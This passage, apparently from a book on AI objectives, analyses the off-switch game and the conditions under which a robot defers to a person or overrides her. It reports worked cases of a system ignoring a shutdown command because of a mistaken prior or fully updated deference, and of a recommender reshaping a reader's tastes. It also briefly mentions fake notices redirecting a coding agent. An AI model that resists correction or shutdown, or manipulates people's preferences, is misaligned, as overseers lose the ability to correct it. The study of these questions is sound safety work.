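The result also depends on the person's decision being linked to the value of the action. If lightning switched the robot off one time in five, regardless of the action's value, leaving the switch exposed would be worth 0.8 × 4, or 3.2, and the robot would prefer to protect itself.

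Later work has generalised the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any probability distribution over the action's value. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, and the robot uses it to estimate what she values. As in the original game, the robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If she is fallible, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about her values, and even then it may still disable it.

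### People who make mistakes

Now suppose the person decides wrongly at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

Acting at once is still worth 4, so deferring is better only when the error rate, e, is below one third. Deferring is worth 6.8 at an error rate of 10% but only 3.2 at 40%, so at 40% the robot overrides her.

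People may be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by assuming that the person allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. When β is 5, she stops the good action 12% of the time and allows the bad one 2% of the time, so deferring is worth about 7.0. When β is 20, those rates rise to 38% and 27%, and deferring is worth about 3.9, slightly less than acting at once.

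A robot should sometimes override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch. But the same reasoning would lead a robot to override a competent adult if it underestimated her judgement.

Designers can give the robot more reason to defer by making it less certain, but this makes it less useful. Suppose that only one of 100 possible actions is good, and the robot can't tell them apart and proposes them in random order. The person will turn down about 50 on average before the robot proposes the right one. In the published model, the robot produces the most value when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants, and extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more options. The basic game also assumes that asking questions has no drawbacks,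 whereas Waymo's requests for remote confirmation left cars blocking junctions.

### When the reason to defer disappears

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the robot can learn about the objective only from the person's decision. Suppose the robot can also run a test that is wrong 5% of the time, while the person is wrong 10% of the time. Acting on the test has an expected value of 8 − 12 × 0.05 = 7.4, compared with 6.8 for deferring without the test. The robot could run the test first and then ask her, but after a favourable result the action has a 98.7% chance of being good. Consulting her would then raise the expected value only if her error rate were below about 2.6%.

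Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more general form of this objection on Arbital, where he called it the "problem of fully updated deference". As a system learns more about what people want, it learns less from their instructions. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. The table shows how quickly the reason weakens for an action that is still worth +10 or −20.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Deferring pays if the error rate is below |
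|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A system may still be uncertain after it has learned all it can, but that uncertainty is no longer a reason to defer. If the person's decision would provide no new information, the system can do no better than choose the option with the highest average value.

A person arguably needs the off switch less if the system has correctly learned her preferences. But a system that has learned them incorrectly will also ignore her if it is certain that it is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot with perfect information about her preferences may still need a switch, since she may know a fact about the world that the robot lacks. The switch helps in that situation only if the robot allows for the possibility that it has missed something.

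Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) constructs assistance games in which a mistake in the system's prior or in its set of possible rewards removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, another name for assistance games.

In the off-switch example, a wrong prior can make the robot ignore a command to stop. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time and tells the robot to stop. If the robot initially put the probability that the action was bad at 20%, her command raises it to 69%. Going ahead would then be worth about −10.8, so the robot stops. If a programming error set the initial probability at 0.1%, her command raises it only to 0.9%. Going ahead still appears to be worth about 9.7, so the robot treats her command as a mistake and continues.

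Designers could respond with a broader prior, but as with the lava in Lavaland, this helps only if the prior includes the possibility that matters. Carey argued for systems whose obedience to shutdown commands depends on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified. This seems wise for a system that can do serious damage, because the people who wrote the prior may not know what they left out. But designers must still prevent the rest of the system from bypassing that module.

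### Preferences that change

In the off-switch game, the person's preferences are fixed, but real preferences change, and the system can help change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

Suppose a reader values an evening with a novel at 5 and an evening with celebrity gossip at 2. After a recommender system shows her gossip for a few months, she values novels at 1 and gossip at 8. Her original preferences favour leaving her with novels, while her later ones favour the change. A system that maximises her reported satisfaction over time has an incentive to change her tastes, whether or not she would have agreed.

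When a system can influence a person's preferences, it cannot simply keep serving her original ones, because people also learn to enjoy things they are glad to have discovered. It also cannot simply ask her which preferences to serve, because her answer depends on when it asks. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a suitable objective when preferences change, and found that each one either allowed influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious.

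Shortening the period over which the system optimises can help, because a recommender that optimises only for one evening gains nothing from changing a reader's tastes for next year. But it would also have no reason to recommend a book with a difficult first chapter that the reader would end up loving. A system that defers to people is therefore not neutral about what they want, and its designers still have to decide which changes in preferences it may cause.

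### The case for fixed objectives

Many engineers who send vehicles to remote places have avoided systems that adapt their plans. Harris and colleagues cite a survey of expert underwater vehicle operators in which the largest concern about adaptive planning was unpredictable behaviour (39.7%). Many operators still prefer scripted routes, such as sailing back and forth across an area. These routes are inefficient, and operators keep a large battery reserve that the vehicle usually doesn't need, but everyone knows where the vehicle should be.

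According to Wagner and colleagues, experts on Mars teams review each new or changed sequence of instructions command by command before they send it to a rover. Such reviews would take too long for the Europa lander, but its team still wanted the software to give the same results from the same inputs so that engineers could check it more easily.

A system that changes its goals is harder to test because it may pursue different goals in the same situation. With ten possible goals, each of which may be active or inactive, testers have 1,024 combinations to consider for each scenario. Attackers could also exploit revisable goals, for example by using fake notices to redirect a coding agent.

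Harris and colleagues reduce the problem by having the vehicle add and remove parts of a plan that people have already approved. The new plan stays close to the original, so operators can predict what the vehicle will do better than if it wrote a plan from scratch.

Still, a fixed objective does not guarantee predictable behaviour. The navy ship's patrols caused no harmful surprises, but its cost function did not specify them. An engineer could read every cost and still have to run the planner to find out where the ship would go. Inspecting the objective also helps only if someone does it properly, as the audit of driving rewards showed.

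### Outside limits, alarms and people who reset

Many working systems pursue a fixed objective within other rules that limit what they may do, and a person changes the objective or takes over when conditions are unfamiliar. Airline crews, for example, reset the cost index, and the exchange's halt on 6 May 2010 interrupted a selling algorithm without changing its objective.

The same limits can apply to many different goals. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* calls them "invariant goals", which a car must always satisfy even though its destination changes from trip to trip. *R-HTN* (2026) describes planning agents with built-in directives, such as staying out of a red zone. Some agents respond only once they are in the zone, while others check whether their plan will take them there. An adaptive agent changes its plan so that its next n actions avoid the zone and the plan still achieves the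 user's goal. If n is 3 but the vehicle needs ten steps to turn, the agent may detect the problem too late to avoid the zone.

The system needs some way to detect unfamiliar conditions that no limit covers. A simple method is to compare predictions with results, but this covers only what the system predicts. In the software that Rizzo and colleagues tested in 2026, designers choose which effects of each action to check. A boat that checks its passenger count will detect that someone has fallen off but miss a fuel leak unless something it checks depends on the fuel.

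An alternative is to measure the system's own uncertainty, but an agent can be confident in a situation it has misunderstood, as with the CoinRun agent that asked for help too late. The system also has to respond correctly once it detects a problem, as Waymo's recall over flooded lanes showed.

Rare conditions make alarms hard to interpret. Suppose one trip in 1,000 involves unfamiliar conditions, and a monitor detects 95% of these but also raises a false alarm on 2% of ordinary trips. In 100,000 trips, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar cases and raises 1,998 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 22 is real. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to approve every request. In the off-switch game, deferring to a person who always says yes is worth 4, the same as not asking.

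The alarm also has to reach somebody in time. In a second experiment by Rizzo and colleagues, two simulated aircraft surveyed areas before deadlines. If one could not finish an area, it reported this to a central controller, which could give the job to the other. As the experimenters made messages less likely to get through, the controller reassigned fewer jobs and the aircraft covered less ground. Rizzo and colleagues suggest letting the aircraft take over each other's goals directly, which would make them less dependent on the controller but give it less control over who does what.

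If nobody answers, the system needs something safe to do while it waits. The underwater vehicles that Harris and colleagues describe can surface and wait for recovery, so in a false alarm the operators lose some data and perhaps have to send the support ship on a detour. But a robotaxi that stops to wait may block an ambulance, and an underwater vehicle beneath sea ice cannot surface.
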